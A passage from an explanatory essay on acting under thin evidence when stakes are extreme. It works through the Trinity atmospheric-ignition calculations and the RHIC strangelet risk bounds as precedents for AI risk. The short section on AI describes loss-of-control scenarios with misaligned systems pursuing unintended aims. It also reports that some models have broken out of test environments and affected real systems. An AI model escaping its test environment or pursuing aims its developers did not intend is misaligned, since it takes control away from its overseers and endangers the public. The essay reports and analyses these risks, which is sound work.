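# Precedents for weighing thin evidence against extreme stakes, and what they offer AI

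## The problem of acting on thin evidence when the stakes are extreme

Scientists and governments usually judge how dangerous something is by counting how often it has done harm. This works well for road traffic. The World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts the number of people killed on the world's roads in 2025 at 1.16 million, or about one in 7,000 people worldwide. The records are also long enough to show a trend. *Rich countries have cut road deaths by more than 30%* (Stobbe, 2026) reports on a study that found the global death rate fell by more than 30 per cent between 1990 and 2023. Next year's total is therefore fairly predictable, even though no one can predict a particular crash.

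During the Second World War, some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. They had no past explosions to study, and they could not run a trial because a bad result would have killed everyone. They had only thin evidence, meaning evidence that consists mostly of theory, models or analogy, with few or no direct observations of the harm in question. The same difficulty has since arisen with particle colliders, extreme climate change, smoke from a nuclear war, engineered microbes and now advanced AI. Each time, somebody had to decide whether to go ahead, and on what terms, before the evidence that would ordinarily settle the matter could exist.

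### Estimates, bounds and expected deaths

Much confusion in these cases comes from mixing up risk estimates and risk bounds. A risk estimate is a figure for how probable an event is, such as the one in 7,000 for road deaths. A risk bound is an upper limit on the probability, and the true value may be far lower or zero.

Drug trials give a simple example of a bound on risk. Suppose that 3,000 patients take a new drug and none of them develops liver failure. If the true risk were *p*, the chance of seeing no case among *n* patients would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. Drug-safety specialists therefore take 3/*n* as the upper limit, here one in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a 2024 paper on drug safety, describes the use of this "rule of 3". Even if the drug is harmless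 to the liver, a trial of only 300 patients would have given a limit of one in 100, because the bound depends on how many patients the researchers tested as well as on how dangerous the drug is.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent examined safety studies for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. The studies used astronomical observations to put upper bounds on the chance of disaster. The results were compatible with a true risk of zero, but Kent argued that if a bound is the only reassurance available, decision-makers should ask whether they would still go ahead if the risk were exactly at the bound. This test can count against activities that are in fact safe. Kent allows that theoretical arguments might strengthen the case for safety, but warns that they are not independent of the bound, because physicists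 need theory to derive it from the observations.

How low a probability has to be depends on how much harm is at stake. Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number it would kill. With 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all of them comes to

10⁻⁹ × (8 × 10⁹) = 8 expected deaths.

Eight is the average number of deaths over a great many imagined repetitions of the gamble. If it is taken once, almost certainly nobody will die, but there is a minute chance that everybody will.

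Kent's case for taking the multiplication seriously rests on two principles of ordinary risk analysis. People are normally averse to risk, so a gamble is at least as bad as the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. And the cost per death does not fall as the toll rises. If *C*(*n*) is the cost of *n* deaths and *p* is the probability of losing all *N* people, then

cost of the gamble ≥ *p* × *C*(*N*) ≥ *C*(*pN*),

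which makes the gamble at least as bad as the certain death of *pN* people. One team of physicists had described a bound of two in 100 million, over the ten years the collider was to run, as safe. In a population of 6 billion that bound allows 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

Alvaro de Rujula, who led that team, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. His objection is understandable, because two in 100 million is about the chance that an American will die in a shark attack in a given year, which few Americans worry about. The collider's risk to any one person is similar, and the expected number of deaths is large only because everyone runs that risk at once. Anyone who accepts Kent's two principles has to take that into account.

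### When tiny probabilities take over

Multiplying probability by lives lost gives results that are much harder to accept once the lives include people who have not been born. Kent calculated roughly that 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, gives 10¹⁷ lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Kent concedes that counting future people is controversial, partly because it is unclear who loses if a generation is never born. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a 2023 survey of earlier cases, cites an analysis with a far higher upper figure of 10⁵⁴ future people. On that figure, the expected loss from a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of extinction would exceed the number of people now on Earth.

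Expected value theory ranks options by the probability-weighted sum of their value. Philosophers call it fanaticism to follow this ranking however small the probabilities become. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bed nets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or fund speculative physics research that has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Expected value theory favours the research even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

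Many people take this as proof that something is wrong with the theory, and have proposed two main repairs. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon and, more recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed ignoring outcomes whose probability is small enough. Many economists, including Kenneth Arrow, prefer to cap utility, so that beyond some point extra lives add almost nothing to the total.

Wilkinson thinks both repairs create worse problems than they solve. Most people would give up the certainty of saving one life for a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a million, and would then make another trade like it. Enough such trades lead to a minute chance of an enormous good, so anyone who rejects the final gamble has to refuse one of the attractive trades along the way. Wilkinson also doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are very reliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely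 to convict on a fingerprint match with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on one with a rate of one in a million. In practice, cut-offs can also miss small risks that add up. A rule of ignoring any risk below one in a million would let through a thousand projects that each carried a risk of one in two million, even though their combined risk is about one in 2,000.

Another objection applies whenever nobody knows the probability well, even if it isn't tiny. If informed people put the chance of a catastrophe anywhere between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², expected deaths range from 8,000 down to 0.008, which is too wide a range to settle whether the risk is acceptable. A calculated risk of one in a billion also provides little reassurance if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake. Benefits can have small probabilities too. Kent admits that a collider might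 lead, in some unforeseeable way, to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. Kent answers that such benefits could show that a risk is worth taking, but never that it is negligible.

These objections are strongest when the probabilities are extremely small. A one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe raises no puzzle about fanaticism, since people insure their houses against less likely events, but the estimate itself may still be a poor guess.

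### Four responses

The people who faced these decisions responded in four main ways. The wartime physicists calculated from theory whether the atmosphere could burn, and tested the bomb once the answer satisfied them. This approach is open only to fields whose theory is reliable enough to support such a decision. The collider physicists bounded the risk partly through observation, reasoning that nature has been producing similar collisions for billions of years. This approach requires a natural process that closely resembles the artificial one.

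When neither theory nor evidence from nature can rule out the worst outcomes, a society can insure against them by paying a known cost now to make an extreme loss less likely or less severe. Some economists argue for cutting greenhouse gas emissions on this ground. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) illustrates how common this instinct is with a choice between losing $20 for certain and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs $19.80 on average, slightly less than the sure loss, yet most people would pay the $20. The argument gets harder when the premium is a large share of a country's income, and harder still when the probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse.

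The remaining response is to pause until more is known. Biologists did this in the 1970s. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* recounts their appeal for a voluntary moratorium on experiments that joined DNA from different organisms until an international conference had assessed the risks. A pause makes sense if the people concerned will keep to it and are likely to learn something by waiting.

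### The precautionary principle

Laws and treaties deal with the same problem through the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. The principle has a forerunner in German environmental policy of the mid-1970s, and by 2003 at least fourteen international documents included some version of it.

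Versions of the precautionary principle vary greatly in strength. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein regards this as a truism, though a useful one against lobbies that demand proof of harm before any regulation. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, from a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, is stronger because it requires whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof, which normally falls on the public. The strictest versions would prohibit an activity until its proponents show that it presents no appreciable risk.

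All of these need some threshold of evidence, or else an imagined harm could stop any project. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines set the threshold at a preliminary scientific evaluation that shows "reasonable grounds for concern". The Commission deliberately kept this test modest because it meant the principle for cases in which scientists have too little information for a detailed evaluation. Sunstein suggests that the weak version could go further and match the response to the evidence, so that a faint sign of harm would justify more research, a clearer sign would justify public disclosure, and an even clearer sign would justify regulation.

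Sunstein objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks of their own, so a rule against creating risk forbids the precaution along with the activity. If a government demands very long testing of new medicines, it protects some patients from bad drugs, but others die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can raise costs so much that people switch to private wells, where the arsenic may be worse. Sunstein concludes that the principle, taken literally, gives no guidance, and that people find it usable only because they overlook some of the risks. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that this is a caricature. Sachs argues that the strong version neither demands zero risk nor ignores trade-offs, but requires firms to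 investigate the dangers of their products before anyone is harmed.

Sunstein's examples mostly set one moderate harm against another, and in those cases the objection is hard to escape. It applies less obviously when only one of the options could end in human extinction. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, likens the stronger forms of the principle to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin gives a definite answer if only one option could lead to extinction. But with enough imagination one can usually find a way for the other option to end in disaster too, perhaps because a ban would prevent a cure or an energy source. The evidential threshold then determines the answer, because it sets which of the imagined disasters count.

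### Why the question arises for AI

Researchers who worry about an AI catastrophe generally have one of three routes in mind. In misuse, people use AI systems to do harm, from committing fraud to making biological weapons. In loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The usual fear is of a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Gradual structural harm builds up, with no single moment of disaster, as people hand over work, learning and judgment to machines. At the extreme, people could no longer take them back.

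The evidence for these risks is very uneven. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates the evidence on AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks as strong, with many recorded incidents. It describes the structural effects on employment and education as still emerging. For catastrophic risks, including loss of control, it finds that the evidence comes mainly from expert assessments and tests of what models can do, although some models have already broken out of test environments and affected real systems. The evidence is uneven even within a single route to harm, since AI-assisted fraud is common but nobody has seen an AI-assisted pandemic.

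The worst outcomes tend to have the least direct evidence. This tells us little about how likely they are, because the evidence would look thin whether or not a catastrophe was coming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The wartime physicists at least had a well-developed theory of nuclear reactions, but AI Impacts found in 2023 that AI researchers had no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, and that few had tried to say how much risk would be acceptable.

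## Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, 1942 to 1946

Atomic bombs get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, powers stars and needs temperatures of millions of degrees. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to his colleague Edward Teller that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller spent the next decade pursuing a hydrogen bomb based on this idea. The idea also raised the fear that a bomb able to ignite deuterium might also ignite the atmosphere.

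Teller raised the danger in the summer of 1942 in Berkeley, California, where J. Robert Oppenheimer had gathered a few theorists to study whether a fission bomb would work. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) recounts the traditional story that they soon decided it would and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. One of the theorists was Hans Bethe, who had worked out the main fusion reactions in the Sun. In a 1991 interview printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Bethe recalled checking Teller's idea and finding it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and react. He thought this quickly convinced Teller.

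Oppenheimer had meanwhile taken a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory and was a leading expert on how radiation carries energy out of hot gas. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer wanted more experiments to confirm that no runaway reaction would occur.

Only some of that work took place before the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, in July 1945. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* describes secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame that supported Compton's estimates of how fast a fireball loses energy. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists relied on theory for that.

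Bethe told Horgan that at Trinity he was completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite, and worried only that the bomb's initiator might fail. Fermi offered bets on whether it would ignite, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. But in October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the difference. Still, the historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reproduces, suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the subject by 1991 and played down the concern that lingered in 1945.

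### The calculation in LA-602

The best-known account of the physics is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. It stayed secret until the 1970s. Its reasoning may differ in detail from what the scientists relied on before the test. Its central finding, that energy loss exceeds energy production at any temperature, was probably the same, because it also appears in an official history of 1947 that Philip Ball quotes in Nautilus.

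A reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated a "safety factor":

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production.

If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out.

On the production side, the main danger came from collisions between two nitrogen nuclei. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. The most productive outcome, a magnesium nucleus plus a helium nucleus, releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The three physicists also considered hydrogen from steam, which an explosion might raise from the ocean, and judged it less dangerous. How fast the nitrogen produces energy depends on how often its nuclei meet and react:

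energy production per nucleus ∝ *n* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × *Q*.

Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, *v* is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and *Q* is the energy from one reaction. The cross section *σ* is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds that occur at a given temperature.

Since nobody had measured *σ*, the three physicists deliberately chose a high value. They assumed that two nuclei would react every time they touched, which gives a *σ* of about two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Measured values for neutrons striking nitrogen reached only about an eighth of a barn, even at the energies where the two reacted most readily. In a second version of the calculation, they allowed for the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which makes fusion much rarer at lower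 temperatures.

The losses come mainly from electrons. Fragments from each reaction transfer energy first to other nuclei and then, more slowly, to the electrons in the hot gas. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer.

The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the safety factor shrank as the temperature rose. It fell to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, and the paper called this "disquieting". Physicists often state such temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV corresponds to roughly 100 billion degrees, several thousand times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

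The narrow margin of 1.6 applies only if something has already heated the air to 10 MeV. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that the reaction could sustain itself only in a sphere of air at least 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. The Trinity test released about 20 kilotons of energy from the fission of roughly one kilogram.

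At the temperatures real bombs produced, the safety factor was also far larger than 1.6. Bethe (1946), writing for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the air or water around an exploding bomb at about a million degrees. Even at 20 million degrees, he calculated, radiation would carry away at least 10²⁶ times as much heat as the most probable reactions would produce.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that Compton scattering would further limit the reaction. In a large fireball, X-rays strike hot electrons on their way out and carry off extra energy. The summary of LA-602 states that this would make a chain reaction in air impossible, but the closing paragraphs say only that it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and allow a "distant probability" that some less simple form of burning might keep itself going. LA-602 adds that even a reaction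 that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

Later work strengthened their case. In 1951, before the first large hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to redo the analysis from first principles. According to Wellerstein, they reached essentially the same conclusion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator on which Alexander Zucker and others measured nitrogen fusion, though nobody told them directly why the government wanted the numbers. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory found that ignition would require the oceans to contain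 twenty times as much deuterium as they do, and a bomb at least 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

### Compton's "three in a million"

The best-known figure for this risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton, published in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her report that Compton would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". People have continued to cite the number, including in a call for AI companies to compute a "Compton constant" of their own.

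Buck's account includes both a limit and a result just below it. Compton could have picked the limit without doing any physics, but the result would have required a calculation, and none that could have produced it is known. Kent points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and no basis for deriving one. The safety factor compares two rates of energy flow, so a value of 1.6 does not directly measure the odds. Deriving a probability from it would also require estimates of how likely the inputs were to be wrong, by how much, and how likely it was that some form of burning had been overlooked.

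In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the puzzle through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe answered that the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise, so the analysis allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities. He called Compton's figure "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". In 1976, after the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the number in the *Bulletin*, Bethe had written that ignition was "simply impossible". He had been less definite soon after the war, when *Time* quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

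Compton may never have given Buck the figure. Ball notes in Nautilus that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe believed that Buck, who had no scientific background, had misunderstood Compton. On the other hand, Kent argues that Compton would surely have corrected an account that made him look reckless with the future of humanity. AI Impacts adds that Compton lived for three more years and was still lecturing in the month before he died. On balance, he probably did give Buck a figure, as a rough expression of how much risk he would have accepted. It is unlikely to have come from the physics, since Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's. Even as a limit it was generous, because a three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts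 to about 7,000 expected deaths.

### A neighbouring calculation that failed

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* cites a newspaper report from that April with similar figures, 4 to 6 megatons expected and about 14 released. The designers had treated lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the fuel, as almost inert. But when hit by the bomb's fast neutrons, it produced a large amount of extra tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

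The error came from the same laboratory as LA-602 and concerned much the same question of which nuclei react in an extremely hot explosion. The yield was about two to four times the prediction. If the safety of the atmosphere had depended on the factor of 1.6 alone, an error that large could have eliminated that margin. It would have made little difference to the other margin, because a bomb would still have needed over a million times as much fission as Trinity.

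The two calculations also had different aims. Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate prediction they could get, which could be too high or too low, while Konopinski and his colleagues exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Exaggeration protects against wrong values for the reactions included in a calculation, but not against overlooking a reaction, as Bravo's designers did. Skilled scientists in every field make such mistakes, so the Los Alamos group's expertise could not by itself guarantee that its answer on ignition was right.

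### What the physicists had and what they lacked

Critics in 1946 complained that the ignition argument stretched existing knowledge too far. Bethe disagreed, because the nuclei would collide at energies below those normally used in the laboratory. He expected new phenomena at higher energies, but at lower ones experiments had always confirmed the theory of how light nuclei react. The main danger was an unknown resonance, an energy at which two nuclei react unusually readily. Bethe found that even with the strongest possible resonance, the reactions would fall many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. Stars provided a partial check, since they contain the abundant elements of air and water at up to 20 million degrees and burn them extremely slowly. Bethe counted this only as supplementary evidence because physicists also relied on theory to determine the temperatures inside stars.

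The question was also narrow, which helped. The feared disaster had one mechanism and only a few candidate reactions, and the size of the nuclei suggested an upper limit on how often they could react. The physicists could therefore assume the worst at each step and still get a reassuring answer.

An earlier reassurance about nuclear energy had much weaker support. *Don't Worry* recounts how *Scientific American* told readers in a 1940 article that fission chain reactions were no threat, because a French experiment had shown one dying out. The finding was correct for the arrangement the French team tested, but within five years engineers had changed the conditions by slowing the neutrons in reactors and using purer fissile material in bombs. The argument that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere was harder to overturn this way because it covered temperatures far higher than any bomb could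 reach.

The project's handling of the question was less impressive than its physics. The people building the weapon were also the ones who assessed the danger. Some officials did hear about it. AI Impacts quotes one of the scientists complaining that the risk got into a document sent to Washington, after which the question kept coming back. There is no sign that an outside body examined the calculations before Trinity. By March 1946, when Bethe wrote his article, people were openly debating whether a bomb could ignite the air, but the first test had taken place eight months earlier. Although a secret wartime project could hardly have asked for the public's consent, it could have asked a separate group of physicists to check the numbers, as Teller did with Breit in 1951.

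There is also no record from before the test of how much doubt would have stopped it. Kent argues that society should agree on such limits well before any experiment that might need them, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate. The omission probably made no difference in 1945, because the safety margin was so large. In 1946 Bethe insisted that a detailed new analysis was "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb, but he did not say what level of risk should stop the test.

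## Strange matter and the Brookhaven collider, 1999 to 2005

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Physicists hoped to break the nuclei down into a gas of nearly free quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. Scientific American's *The Safety of Strangelets* says the magazine received many worried letters after an article about the project appeared that March. In July the magazine printed a letter asking whether the collisions might create a miniature black hole, with a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek.

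Wilczek played down that danger but mentioned another, the "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC might produce strangelets, subatomic lumps of a new and stable form of matter. He thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history, traces the public alarm to this attempt at reassurance. On 18 July the *Sunday Times* in London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, announced the next day that scientists had examined the question and found "no chance" of disaster (Physics World, *newspaper heightens collider fears*).

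Marburger also asked four physicists, Wilczek among them, to review the danger. Their report, by Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, appeared that September. So did a separate analysis from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*

### How a strangelet could consume the Earth

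Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. Identical quarks cannot share a quantum state, so when many of them crowd together, some have to occupy high-energy states. A third kind, the strange quark, would make more low-energy states available. Strange quarks are heavier, which adds energy, but if the lower states reduced the total by more than the extra mass added, a lump containing many strange quarks would be more stable than an ordinary nucleus. Ordinary nuclei could not easily turn into such lumps by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to change at once.

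The danger depends on the strangelet's electric charge. A positive strangelet would collect electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in, like an exotic nucleus. A negative one would attract a nucleus and absorb it. This would briefly make the strangelet positive, but it would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. Dar and colleagues calculated that at about 0.3 billionths of a gram it would sink to the centre of the Earth. Above 1.5 billionths of a gram it would be larger than an atom and could keep growing whatever its charge, until the planet was a ball about 100 metres in radius.

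Kent lists five conditions that would all have to hold:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets can be both negatively charged and reasonably stable.
3. Gold collisions at RHIC can produce such strangelets.
4. A strangelet made there survives the impacts that slow it to rest.
5. It then fuses with nuclei in a runaway reaction.

Busza and colleagues had theoretical objections to the first three. Strange matter would be stable only if a key constant in their models lay below its usual value, and searches for it had found none. Surface effects would destabilise small lumps, much as they make light nuclei less stable than iron. Because strange quarks are heavier, a strangelet should contain slightly fewer of them than of the other kinds, which would give it a positive charge. Theory and data both suggested that lower-energy machines would make strangelets more readily than RHIC. *Accelerator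 Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) notes that physicists had looked for strangelets at two such machines, at Brookhaven and CERN, without success.

There is less reason to doubt the last two conditions. Kent considers them plausible if the first three hold, and Busza and colleagues knew of nothing that would stop a dangerous strangelet from growing.

### The cosmic-ray argument

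Physicists had considered a similar question 16 years earlier. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy all known forms of matter. In *How stable is our vacuum?*, Hut and Rees (1983) looked for reassurance in cosmic rays, the fast particles that travel through space. These have been colliding with one another since long before the Earth formed, sometimes with far more energy than any accelerator can supply, without triggering such a change. The cosmic-ray argument is the inference that a collision is safe because nature has produced similar collisions for billions of years without disaster. Hut writes in *Vacuum Stability* that he extended the argument to heavy nuclei in a talk at a Brookhaven conference in September 1983.

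The arithmetic resembles that of a drug trial in which no patient falls ill. If nature has carried out *N* similar collisions without harm, the chance of disaster in each is unlikely to be much above 1/*N*. For a machine that makes *n* collisions,

risk bound ≈ *n* ÷ *N*.

RHIC was due to make about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions over ten years. Busza and colleagues updated Hut's count of natural collisions and put the chance that RHIC would destabilize the vacuum below 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

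The argument about strangelets relied on the Moon, which has iron-rich soil and no atmosphere to shield it. In 5 billion years, cosmic-ray iron has struck lunar iron about 10²⁸ times with at least the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator, and the Moon has not become strange matter. Dividing the number of RHIC collisions by 10²⁸ would give a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ on the risk.

But a strangelet made on the Moon might be much less dangerous than one made at RHIC. In a collider, two beams of equal energy meet head-on, so anything formed in the middle can be almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so anything formed in the middle of that collision flies onward at nearly the speed of light. Dar and colleagues estimated that a strangelet moving faster than about a tenth of the speed of light would probably shatter against the next nucleus it met. Every strangelet made on the Moon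 might therefore have broken up harmlessly, while one made at RHIC could stop within a centimetre of concrete and begin to grow. If so, the Moon's survival would not be evidence that RHIC was safe.

### The bounds for a ten-year run

Busza and colleagues thought it very unlikely that strangelets would form only in the middle of a collision. They expected them mainly among the fragments that keep the motion of the original nuclei, and on the Moon some of those fragments would be nearly at rest. To allow for break-up they reduced the number of lunar collisions by a factor of a million:

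risk bound = (2 × 10¹¹) ÷ (lunar collisions × 10⁻⁶).

The answer depends on which lunar collisions resemble RHIC's closely enough to count. In the table, "gold" means all very heavy nuclei. The last column shows each bound multiplied by the world population at the time, about 6 billion.

| Lunar collisions that count | Number in 5 billion years | Risk bound, ten-year run | Expected deaths at the bound |
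|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²⁸ | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| "Gold" on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | None | 6 billion |

Busza and colleagues gave most weight to the first row because they expected lower energies to favour strangelets and thought iron was a reasonable substitute for gold. The collisions most like RHIC's give no bound. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that the committee mentioned this in its analysis but left it out of its summary of conclusions.

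Dar and colleagues avoided the problem of fast strangelets by considering natural head-on collisions. Two cosmic rays occasionally collide in space with nearly equal and opposite motion, and a strangelet formed this way would be slow. It would drift in the interstellar gas until the gas collapsed into a star, then consume the star in something like a supernova explosion.

If *p* is the chance that a single RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet, the average star would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them. A typical galaxy has some 25 billion stars, and the strangelets would have built up over 10 billion years, so the galaxy would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years. The CERN physicists assumed that strangelets could cause at most half that number without anyone noticing, which gives

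2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* < 0.0025, so *p* < 10⁻¹⁹.

Over 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, this gives a bound of 2 in 100 million. If the strangelet takes up to a billion years to destroy the Earth, the bound rises to 2 in a million. For the more energetic heavy-ion collisions that CERN itself was planning, Dar and colleagues found a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller, which would mean a bound of roughly one in 1,000 over ten years. They advised further work.

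The supernova argument also has a gap. A strangelet at RHIC would need to last only about a ten-millionth of a second to come to rest and start growing, but one in space would have to last millions of years to end up in a star. Strangelets with lifetimes in between could destroy the Earth without having destroyed a star. Kent adds that strangelets might react harmlessly with hydrogen, the main gas between the stars, but still grow among the heavier nuclei on Earth.

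In a revised version of their report, Busza and colleagues accepted that no bound based purely on observation was entirely satisfactory. They blamed this on the worst-case approach, which had led to assumptions that "bend, if not break, the laws of physics". They calculated that if iron can stand in for gold and lower energies count, the supernova bound falls from 2 in 100 million to about 10⁻²¹. The evidence from the stars is the same in both cases, so the difference of more than 10¹³-fold comes entirely from theoretical assumptions. As Kent points out, nobody should trust a bound more than the assumptions behind it. A bound of 10⁻²¹ is therefore of little use to someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that iron behaves differently from gold.

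### A "comfortable margin of error"

The lunar bounds in the first version of the Brookhaven report were ten times weaker than in the later version. Two of them were about 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 100,000, and the committee described both as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A 1 in 10,000 risk would mean 600,000 expected deaths.

Kent suggests how four able physicists could have made such a remark. They had calculated that if RHIC made one dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 on the Moon. If a random event is expected to happen *m* times on average, the chance that it never happens is e⁻ᵐ. The chance that the Moon would have escaped all 10,000 is therefore e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. Since the Moon is still there, disaster at RHIC cannot be close to certain.

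But the public wanted to know about small risks. If the chance of disaster at RHIC is *q*, the expected number of lunar strangelets is 10,000 × *q*, and

chance that the Moon survives = e^(−10,000 × *q*).

If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the Moon's chance of surviving is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. It is a mistake to assume that a number as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ must stay negligible after any reasonable adjustment, because the adjustment belongs in the exponent. All the lunar bounds rest on similarly weak evidence. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, each would be about three times higher, for the same reason that the drug-trial rule uses 3/*n* and not 1/*n*.

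Dar and colleagues made a related mistake when they wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk is 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to one expected catastrophe over 500 million years.

Busza and colleagues removed the phrase about a comfortable margin after Kent criticised it, and added a statement that they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. By Kent's account, the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first version of the report, and Brookhaven apparently never sought new approval based on the revised one. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the unrevised report.

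### How small a risk would be small enough

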